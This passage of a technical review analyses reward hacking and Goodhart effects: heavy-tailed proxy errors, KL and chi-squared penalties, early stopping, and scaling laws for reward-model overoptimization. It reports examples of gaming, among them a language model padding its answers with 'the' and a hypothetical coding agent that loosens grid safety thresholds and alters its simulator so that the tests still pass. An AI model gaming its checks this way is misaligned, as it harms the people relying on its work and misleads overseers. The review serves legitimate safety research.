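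Light-tailed errors can also cause trouble if they depend on *G*. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *G* is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when *G* is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling options with large errors. As the score threshold rises, the average *G* of the options above it goes to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because middling options with *G* near 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. With either limit, optimization gains little, whereas the gain would be unlimited if the best options had the same errors as the middling ones.

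Gui and colleagues prove a more damaging version, in which *G* is bounded and the error is normal with a spread that depends on *G*. Extreme selection then leads to whichever value of *G* has the widest spread. If that value is bad, the optimizer does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where optimization failed, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83 percent. Majka and El-Mhamdi's conclusion that dependence doesn't change the outcome for light-tailed errors is therefore true of their Gaussian model but not in general.

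When the proxy's error has heavy tails and depends on *G*, the average *G* can go to minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 constructs such a case, even though the error has mean zero and the same small variance for every value of *G*. Only the heaviness of the error's tail varies with *G*, and the tail is heaviest for the worst options.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown them. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, though in it an ordinary mistake produces an apparently heavy-tailed error.

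### Why a penalty on drift may not help

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often penalize drift from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is small if the trained policy gives most outputs nearly the same probability as the original. The hope is that a policy that stays close can't do much gaming. Kwa and colleagues' first four theorems test this hope:

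- **Theorem 1:** if a reward is heavy-tailed, some other distribution has as high an average reward as you like and as small a KL divergence as you like.
- **Theorem 2:** if it is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average.
- **Theorem 3:** Theorem 1 carries over to policies that write text one token at a time.
- **Theorem 4:** if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

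For example, if a reward has a tail of 1/x³, raising the probability of rewards above a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 adds about 15 to the average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.024. If the true value is light-tailed, it can hardly have changed, by Theorem 2, so nearly all of the added 15 is error.

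Theorem 4 can be explained by the form of the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. If such a policy exists, it multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^{M/β}. Since *M* = *G* + ξ, e^{M/β} equals e^{G/β} times e^{ξ/β}. If *G* and ξ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of *G*, which shifts exactly as if the developers had trained on the true objective.

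Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together, in which case the true value could still rise. They did produce the bad outcome in a small language model by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model filled its answers with that word and the proxy reward passed a billion, although they note that capping the reward would have prevented this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that penalizing the Rényi divergence, a different measure of drift, limits reward inflation.

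#### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that optimizing the proxy achieves no more true value than not optimizing at all. This is much milder than the name suggests. The designer has wasted some effort and is left with the same true value as before, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the losses can be unlimited.

If the error is independent of *G*, selecting above a threshold can't push the average *G* below its starting value, because an option with a higher *G* is always at least as likely to pass. A theorem of this type can therefore predict results worse than no optimization only if it assumes that the error depends on *G*.

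The starting point may not be harmless, though. For a language model, it is the model before alignment training. If that training achieves nothing and the model is capable enough to do serious damage, the result could be very bad.

### What the tails of real proxies look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models current in 2024, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal, but the Starling scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

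Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the paper also reports a search for inputs that Starling scored very highly. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would raise a policy's average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

Kwa and colleagues take the light tails of the scores as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were also independent of the true value, Theorem 4 would predict that optimizing a reward model keeps increasing the true reward. But earlier experiments had found that the true reward eventually falls. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value. So even for the reward models they tested, light tails alone didn't show whether optimization would keep helping.

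Later measurements vary more. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of reward scores separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses for each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded scale, so their result isn't evidence of the rare, enormous errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorems. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can have a heavy tail, because it has only finitely many inputs and so a highest score. Kwa and colleagues count a tail as heavy if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range that exists.

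Gui and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring answers are correct, which is closer to what matters. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one programming benchmark. There, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. With a 7B Starling model, choosing among 32 was 16.5 points less accurate than picking an answer at random.

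They also tested whether anyone could have predicted the failures without knowing the correct answers. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where considering fewer answers would help, while a measure that compared top scores with correctness did very well. This casts doubt on inferring safety from the shape of the scores alone, as Kwa and colleagues did.

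These theorems predict anything from unlimited success to unlimited harm, depending on the tail of the error and how it varies with *G*. Neither property follows from the premise that a proxy is imperfect, which weakens the argument that the theorems can replace the record of gaming.

The shape of the tail depends on the source of the options as well as on the proxy. The same Starling model gave clearly light-tailed scores on Llama's text but ambiguous ones on random tokens. A successor to deep learning would generate different options, so measurements on today's models might not carry over to a new paradigm.

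Even measurements on the right system can miss flaws that appear only at extreme scores. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-N until *N* is around 1/δ, so a sample of a thousand would almost never reveal a flaw in the top millionth. In one set of their simulations, the error's tail was only mildly heavy, so accuracy was still improving at *N* = 512, the largest value they tried, although their theorem guarantees that it eventually falls back to the average.

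## When optimizing a proxy begins to reduce the true reward

A designer who has to use an imperfect proxy would want to know how far it is safe to optimize it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimizing a proxy in a Markov decision process can raise the true reward at first and lower it later.

### Why the true reward can turn

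With finitely many states and actions, the visit counts of all policies form a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Since value is linear in visit counts, a reward function is a direction in this space, and optimizing the reward means going as far as possible in that direction within the polytope.

The boat's visit counts vary in only two dimensions, and its polytope is a triangle. At one corner, the boat always races. At the second, it leaves the course immediately and circles in the lagoon forever. At the third, it shuttles between the course and the lagoon, earning nothing on either objective. The side between the first two corners contains the policies that never leave the lagoon after entering it.

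A boat that acts at random starts inside the triangle. Suppose training follows the path of steepest ascent, moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first the path is straight, and both rewards rise because the boat shuttles less and spends more time both racing and circling. When the path reaches the side of the triangle, the boat never leaves the lagoon, so it can't shuttle any less, and the path turns to follow the side. From there, the boat can score more points only by replacing racing with circling, and the true value falls to zero.

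Whether a turn makes the true reward fall depends partly on the *angle* between the two reward functions, measured after projecting their directions onto the flat space that contains the polytope (here, the plane of the triangle). This angle, another of the STARC distances, runs from 0° for identical rankings to 180° for opposite ones. If it is below 90°, the true reward rises on the first stretch. When the path hits its first face, the true reward can start to fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to that face. In the boat example, these angles are 80° and 21°.

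The table follows steepest ascent in three versions of the game, which differ only in how many points the boat gets for each step of circling:

| Points for circling | Angle between rewards | True value at start | True value at the side | Final true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55° | 2.75 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 62° | 2.75 | 4.57 | 0 |
| 2 | 80° | 2.75 | 3.48 | 0 |

In the first version, the path turns towards racing when it reaches the side, so the true value keeps rising. In the other two, it turns towards circling.

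A larger polytope has many faces, so the path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy never rises faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it. The path therefore meets later faces at an angle closer to a right angle, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimization continues. Real training methods don't follow steepest ascent exactly, but the researchers expect most of them to approximate it.

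### How often random proxies turned harmful

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments from several families: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, trees, and random decision processes with 2 to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, $R_0$ and $R_1$, and set a random share of the values to zero. $R_0$ served as the true reward, and the proxies were mixtures of the two:

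$$R_t = (1-t)R_0 + tR_1$$

Each pair had ten proxies, at increasing distances from the true reward. The experimenters optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour, and recorded the true reward at every level. Two training methods gave similar results.

The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. The points aren't independent, because ten proxies share each pair of rewards and each proxy counts once per training method.

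Unlike the nine proxies in Pan and colleagues' study, these proxies were not designed to study gaming. Nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable, since a random mixture is almost never equivalent to the true reward. Yet the true reward dropped in fewer than one case in five, so hackability is a poor predictor of whether optimizing a proxy will reduce it.

The figure could be too high or too low for proxies that people design. Designers try to get the reward right, so their proxies may be closer to the true objective than a random mixture is. But their mistakes are also less random. Someone who forgets to reward an attribute omits it in every state, and an optimizer can exploit that consistently. The figure also depends on which distances, discount factors and environment sizes the experiment included. It counts any drop, and small drops were much more common than large ones. The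 optimizer had a perfect model of each environment, so the experiment leaves out exploration, neural networks and other complications of real training.

In follow-up experiments on random decision processes, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward led to earlier peaks in true reward and larger drops afterward, consistent with the geometry. But the angle explained only about 8 percent of the variation in drop size and 12 percent in peak position. The number of states made almost no difference.

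### Stopping before the turn

Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but does know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' Theorem 1 identifies which changes of policy are then risky. Some reward function within that angle prefers policy A to policy B exactly when

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_B) - J_1(\pi_A)}{\lVert F^{\pi_B} - F^{\pi_A} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

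The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance between the policies' visit counts. On the right, $MR_1$ is the projected proxy, and its length is the maximum possible gain per unit of distance. A step from A to B is safe if it gains at least sin θ times that maximum per unit of distance. If it gains less, its direction is far enough from the projected proxy's that the step could reduce the true reward.

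This gives an early stopping rule, which is to stop before the first unsafe step. If the rate of gain never increases along the path, as with steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true value of any policy on the path.

In the version of the boat game that gives a reward of 2 for circling, a step along the side increases the proxy reward at 36 percent of the maximum rate. This is below sin 80°, or 98 percent, so the rule stops training at the side, where the true value peaks at 3.48. But the rule also stops there in the version that gives a reward of 1, even though continuing would have raised the true value from 5 to 10.

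In the experiments, too, early stopping prevented every drop in true reward but gave up reward that could have been gained. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in random decision processes to about 44 percent in the cliff environments. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as further optimization could reduce *any* reward function within the angle, and the true reward usually isn't that one.

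It also needs a correct bound on the angle. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20° in the game that awards 2 would let the boat continue into the lagoon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data behind a learned reward, or from an expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. Either way, the designer needs evidence about the true objective before the theorem is useful.

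### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define hacking as doing worse than a base policy, start from a correlation instead of an angle. If the proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy, their Theorem 5.1 limits how much a new policy can lose:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is the correlation, and each Δ is a reward's average improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. It is large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does.

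The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With the right penalty, the best policy can't be worse than the base policy, because staying at the base policy makes the bound zero. Laidlaw and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee an improvement in general. In the boat example, with a random base policy and 2 points for circling, the best penalized policy has a true value of 3.64, up from 2.75, and the theorem guarantees at least 3.14.

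They tested the penalty in five environments, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. In the insulin simulator they swapped the roles of the rewards, so that health is now the true objective and cost is the proxy. The table gives median true rewards, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
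|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain every time, though the gain was small for COVID policy and the chatbot. But these results use the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward.

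Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer couldn't tune the penalty this way in practice. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with correlation *r*. In the same units, its worst-case improvement is

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

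This guarantee is the exact worst case, so it is always at least as strong as Laidlaw and colleagues'. For the boat, the best policy hardly changes, but its guaranteed true value rises from 3.14 to 3.31.

In experiments on the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the new method optimizes for them. Policies trained with the older method still sometimes did things that the base policy never did, which the guarantee does not cover. The network that estimated the divergence had not been trained enough to penalize this behavior properly, and training it for longer reduced the problem.

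Liu and colleagues still had to choose the correlation *r*, and they know of no principled way to do it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee may fail.

### Where the curve turns for language models

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true reward in language models before most of this theory existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the true objective. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized against those, and tracked the gold score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

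$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where each method has its own α and β. Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*N* and *d* = e^{α/β − 1} for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the data to *N* = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better gold scores. The gold score of a policy with five times as many parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which is a little surprising if you expect stronger models to find flaws sooner.

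The constants come from fitting the curve, though, so someone has to measure part of it first. The constants for one optimizer also don't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-*N* for a similar amount of optimization, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a general reason: a small change can concentrate on a flaw near the starting policy, while a large change may go somewhere the proxy is accurate. This makes it hard to use today's curves to forecast a successor paradigm with a different optimizer.

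The shape does carry over to some other methods. *Direct alignment* methods train on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them well.

#### More than one shape

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, for best-of-*N* and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization pressure increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

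The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers are good (true reward 1) if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 percent, and bad (true reward 0) otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-*N* then changes direction twice, rising from 0.41 at *N* = 1 to 0.63 at *N* = 3 and falling to 0.29 at *N* = 25 before climbing towards 1. For best-of-*N*, the claim holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. The paper also gives equations for the best stopping point, but solving them requires true scores for a sample of answers.

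#### More data, and earlier falls

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true reward is at most

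$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

So it makes sense to let *K* grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Once there is plenty of data, doubling it allows only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, although plain log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy model. These results are more about how high the peak is than where it occurs. The theorem also doesn't predict that true reward will fall. For the proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof, average true reward always equals average proxy reward, so at worst extra optimization leaves average true reward unchanged.

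Whether the true reward falls can depend on the task. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used a learned verifier to pick short computer programs by their surface features, and ran the programs to get the true reward. In a small programming language, the true reward peaked near *N* = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by *N* = 2,048. In a richer language with about ten billion possible programs, it levelled off instead. The fall in the small language counts as a drop for Karwowski and colleagues but not as hacking for Laidlaw and colleagues, because the true reward stayed above its starting value of 0.08. In a separate reinforcement learning run on a language model, the true reward fell by 90 percent while the proxy kept rising.

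The true reward can also start falling almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. If accuracy rose at all, it peaked before most people would have thought to check.

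### Possible gaming and gaming at a given pressure

All three versions of the boat game are hackable, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not distinguish between them. Yet fully optimizing the proxy produces the best possible behaviour in one version and the worst possible in the other two, depending on whether circling earns 1 point or 1.2 points.

To predict gaming at a particular level of optimization pressure, a forecaster needs a quantity such as the angle or correlation between the proxy and the true reward, or the fitted constants of a curve. Theory can turn such quantities into a stopping point or a guarantee, but estimating them takes some evidence about the true objective. Without that evidence, these results establish only that strong optimization can lead to gaming, which isn't enough for theorems to replace the record.

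## How much information a safe proxy must carry

A designer's knowledge of the true objective affects the system only through the proxy, so we can ask how many bits of that knowledge the proxy must carry before strong optimization is safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on this number in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their theorem assumes no particular learning method, and it predicts how well a strong optimizer will do, not just that the proxy misranks some pair of policies. This makes it closer to what the substitution argument needs than most earlier results.

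### Random behaviour and random objectives

In the paper's model, an *outcome* is a whole future, such as all the prompts, data and test logs that a coding agent will ever see. A *consequentialist* objective scores only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about. The section comparing the assumptions covers designs that score actions instead. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

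Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two kinds of ignorance:

- The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A robot running a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing an objective that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

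The expected true reward of a random policy can differ greatly from that of optimizing a random objective, because the first samples from policies and the second samples from outcomes. Suppose 901 of 1,000 policies lead to the same harmless outcome, with a true reward of 1, and the other 99 each lead to a different bad outcome, with a reward of 0. A random policy has an expected true reward of 0.901. A random objective is equally likely to rank any of the 100 outcomes highest, so optimizing it gives an expected true reward of 0.01.

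Performance is *catastrophic* if it falls below a safety threshold, which can lie almost anywhere between the two values, so the word covers a wide range of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes new reference points: the value if nobody deploys an agent, and the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. It measures harm by how far performance falls from the first towards the second, so a robot that knocks over a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe. The paper rejects the best possible performance, which Wang and Huang use as a reference point.

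### The bound

Theorem 1 concerns the mutual information between the true reward *r*\* and the proxy *r̂*, which is roughly the number of bits about the true reward that the designer has to supply. If the agent's expected true reward is at least the threshold *v*, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability *v* and one with probability *b*. The baseline *b* is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation, which is added to allow for negative rewards. If every reward is 0 or 1, *b* can be just the primordial value. The *attainability* *a* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. The theorem uses the attainability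 of the most attainable outcome.

The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Naming one safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a long list of them. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case along these lines:

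1. Each outcome is safe or unsafe, independently of the others. Divide the outcomes at random into 1/*a* groups. The environment makes one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which.
2. The agent chooses whichever outcome the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group, so the proxy needs a good top choice in every group.
3. With no information, a top choice is safe with probability *b*. Raising that to *v* takes at least as many bits as the KL divergence.
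4. The groups' rewards are independent, so bits about one group don't help with another, and the costs add up.

### Megabytes or terabytes

With an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is under 0.3 megabytes, which is far from prohibitive. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the bound to only about 0.7 megabytes.

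Developers already collect more data than this minimum. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 26 million curated preference comparisons. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the set could contain up to 11 times the minimum. The real figure is lower because many comparisons have predictable answers. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that a proxy is safe, since the theorem gives a necessary amount of information, not a sufficient one.

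A proxy's size also limits how much information it can carry. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for reward models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. With the same threshold and baseline, the bound would exceed this capacity once attainability fell below about one in 12 billion.

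So everything depends on the inputs:

| Attainability | Baseline | Minimum information (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.29 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 0.29 terabytes |
| One in a million | 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues reach much larger amounts in their example of a coding agent, using assumed rather than measured figures. They suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes, which makes millions or billions of terabytes.

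The first supposition also confuses how hard it is to pick out *some* safe outcome, which the KL divergence reflects, with the length of a full description of a particular one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes about seven bits, even if each outcome is a terabyte long. The requirement reaches terabytes per entry only if safe outcomes are as rare as in the bottom row of the table.

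That might not be absurd, because almost every random terabyte of data is gibberish. But a short rule can exclude gibberish from all outcomes at once. The theorem doesn't account for such rules, because it assumes that one outcome's reward reveals nothing about any other's.

### Can the proxy generalize?

This independence assumption gives absurd results if you apply it to exact outcomes, because it treats two futures that differ in one coin flip as having unrelated values. Suppose the agent's observations include 1,000 fair coin flips that it can't influence. No exact outcome then has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound is more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

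Theorem 2 allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but *a* is now the attainability of a whole cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little. In a deterministic environment, if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no more attainable than any outcome in it.

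The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. Then about 63 percent of cells contain something attainable, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real environments are presumably somewhere in between. "The grid has no blackouts this year" is a very attainable cell, but it includes futures where the agent did something terrible elsewhere, so its outcomes don't all have equal reward, as the condition requires. The cells have to be fine enough to separate such futures, and nobody knows how fine that is.

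Even in Theorem 2, different cells are unrelated. At the opposite extreme, if the true reward is a weighted sum of ten measurable attributes and 16 bits are enough for each weight, then 160 bits specify it, however many outcomes there are. Human preferences are surely more complicated than that, but preferences about different possible futures are still related. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes reducing the alignment problem to generalization, and notes that the field lacks a general theory that makes the relationship precise.

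The independence assumption includes a probability distribution over true rewards. Theorem 1 therefore implies that every proxy with too little information does badly on average, whereas the existence result shows only that some proxies are catastrophic. Cross and colleagues suggest that a distribution favouring simple functions would be natural for proxies, because machine learning tends to find simple functions. Independent rewards are about as far from simple as possible. If true rewards are simple too, a proxy may need much less information.

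Still, independence can be a useful approximation. Aouad and colleagues also assume independent rewards, and the scaling law they derive explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments. In their model, the fraction *p* of responses relevant to a prompt plays much the same role as attainability. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand comparisons can raise the true reward by at most 0.06 standard deviations, and a million by at most 1.5.

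But no catastrophe occurs in their model, because a policy that ignores rewards earns the same on average as one that optimizes a random objective. Theorem 1 predicts catastrophe only where the contemporary value is well above the primordial value. We would also have to examine a real environment to find out whether it has that gap.

### Knowledge that the objective ignores

Theorem 1 also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy without learning anything about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. Removing this assumption can greatly reduce the information needed. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe. A designer who knew which outcomes were attainable could name a safe one using fewer than ten bits on average. If the agent proposed attainable outcomes one at a time and the designer answered yes or no, they would find a safe one after about a hundred answers.

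Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy during use, but leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. The method requires a designer who can judge an outcome before it happens and an agent that describes that outcome honestly. If safe outcomes were one in a billion, it would still need about a billion answers from the designer.

The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable results reveals nothing about what people want. In their second paper, Marklund and colleagues explain that the world as it is does reveal something, because people have improved it and still do, and because they evolved to want things that Earth already had, such as oxygen. These points make the assumption less plausible but don't refute it, since they concern the future without an agent, not everything that a powerful agent could reach.

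Language models already know a lot about human preferences, but that knowledge counts toward the bound only if it affects the proxy. The theorem assumes an agent that knows the environment perfectly, possibly including how people would react to every outcome, and still maximizes the proxy. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. It could do all this while knowing that the utility company would be horrified.

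Knowledge helps if it is part of the objective. Developers can build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so that preferences learned from ordinary text count towards the information the bound requires. This information costs much less than new comparisons.

Designers could also reward whatever people would approve of, and leave the agent to use its knowledge of people to work out what that is. Such an objective could be very short and still quite accurate. The theorem would not apply to it, either because the proxy would draw on what the agent had learned about its environment, or because approval would be evidence about the value of many outcomes. However, a strong optimizer may find ways to fool whatever predicts or records the approval.

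### A poor proxy and a limited optimizer

The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes the proxy exactly. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers weaker optimization. It assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a penalty keeps it close to that starting point. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive limit on the number of bits, optimizing some proxy within that limit at some level of pressure beats the contemporary value.

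The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As optimization pressure rises from zero, the true value initially changes at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little optimization helps.

In the example with 1,000 policies, suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 for each outcome. This proxy carries less than 0.01 bits of information about each outcome. The best amount of optimization pressure raises the chance of a safe outcome from 90.1 to about 92.3 percent. Unlimited pressure lowers it to about 8 percent, because one of the 99 bad outcomes usually gets the highest noise.

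Theorem 3 guarantees only that *some* proxy works. Reversing the sign of the proxy in this example leaves its information unchanged but makes even slight optimization harmful. The theorem also doesn't help a designer find the right amount of optimization pressure.

The paper's abstract applies the results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", which goes too far given the independence assumption. In the conclusion, Marklund and colleagues are more careful about the systems themselves, noting that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then freeze the parameters, so a deployed system isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. The paper leaves the conditions for safety to future work.

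### Limits from finite samples

Other impossibility results concern the number of messages or samples needed. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as *N* agents, including humans, who exchange messages until they roughly agree about *M* objectives. In the worst case, they must exchange at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, where ε is the disagreement they tolerate. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

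This formula has the same weakness as the terabyte estimate. With 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 660,000 bits, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The number of bits becomes impractical only if there are enormously many objectives, for instance if nearly every state of the world needs its own. Nayebi also proves that agreement is achievable, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives.

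A second result is about rare states. Nayebi constructs a case where two agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Their beliefs differ by a tiny amount ν, and they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before sending a message. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states *D*, the number of samples grows exponentially, reaching around 10⁴³ when *D* = 100.

Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. But the proof is about how much agents must communicate to reach agreement, and it doesn't model an optimizer exploiting a proxy. The exponential amount of communication also comes from choosing an exponentially small difference in beliefs. Such a difference, averaged over all states, can hardly change the score either agent expects on an objective that ranges from 0 to 1. It becomes dangerous if an optimizer steers towards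 the rare states that nobody sampled, or if the stakes there are extreme. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

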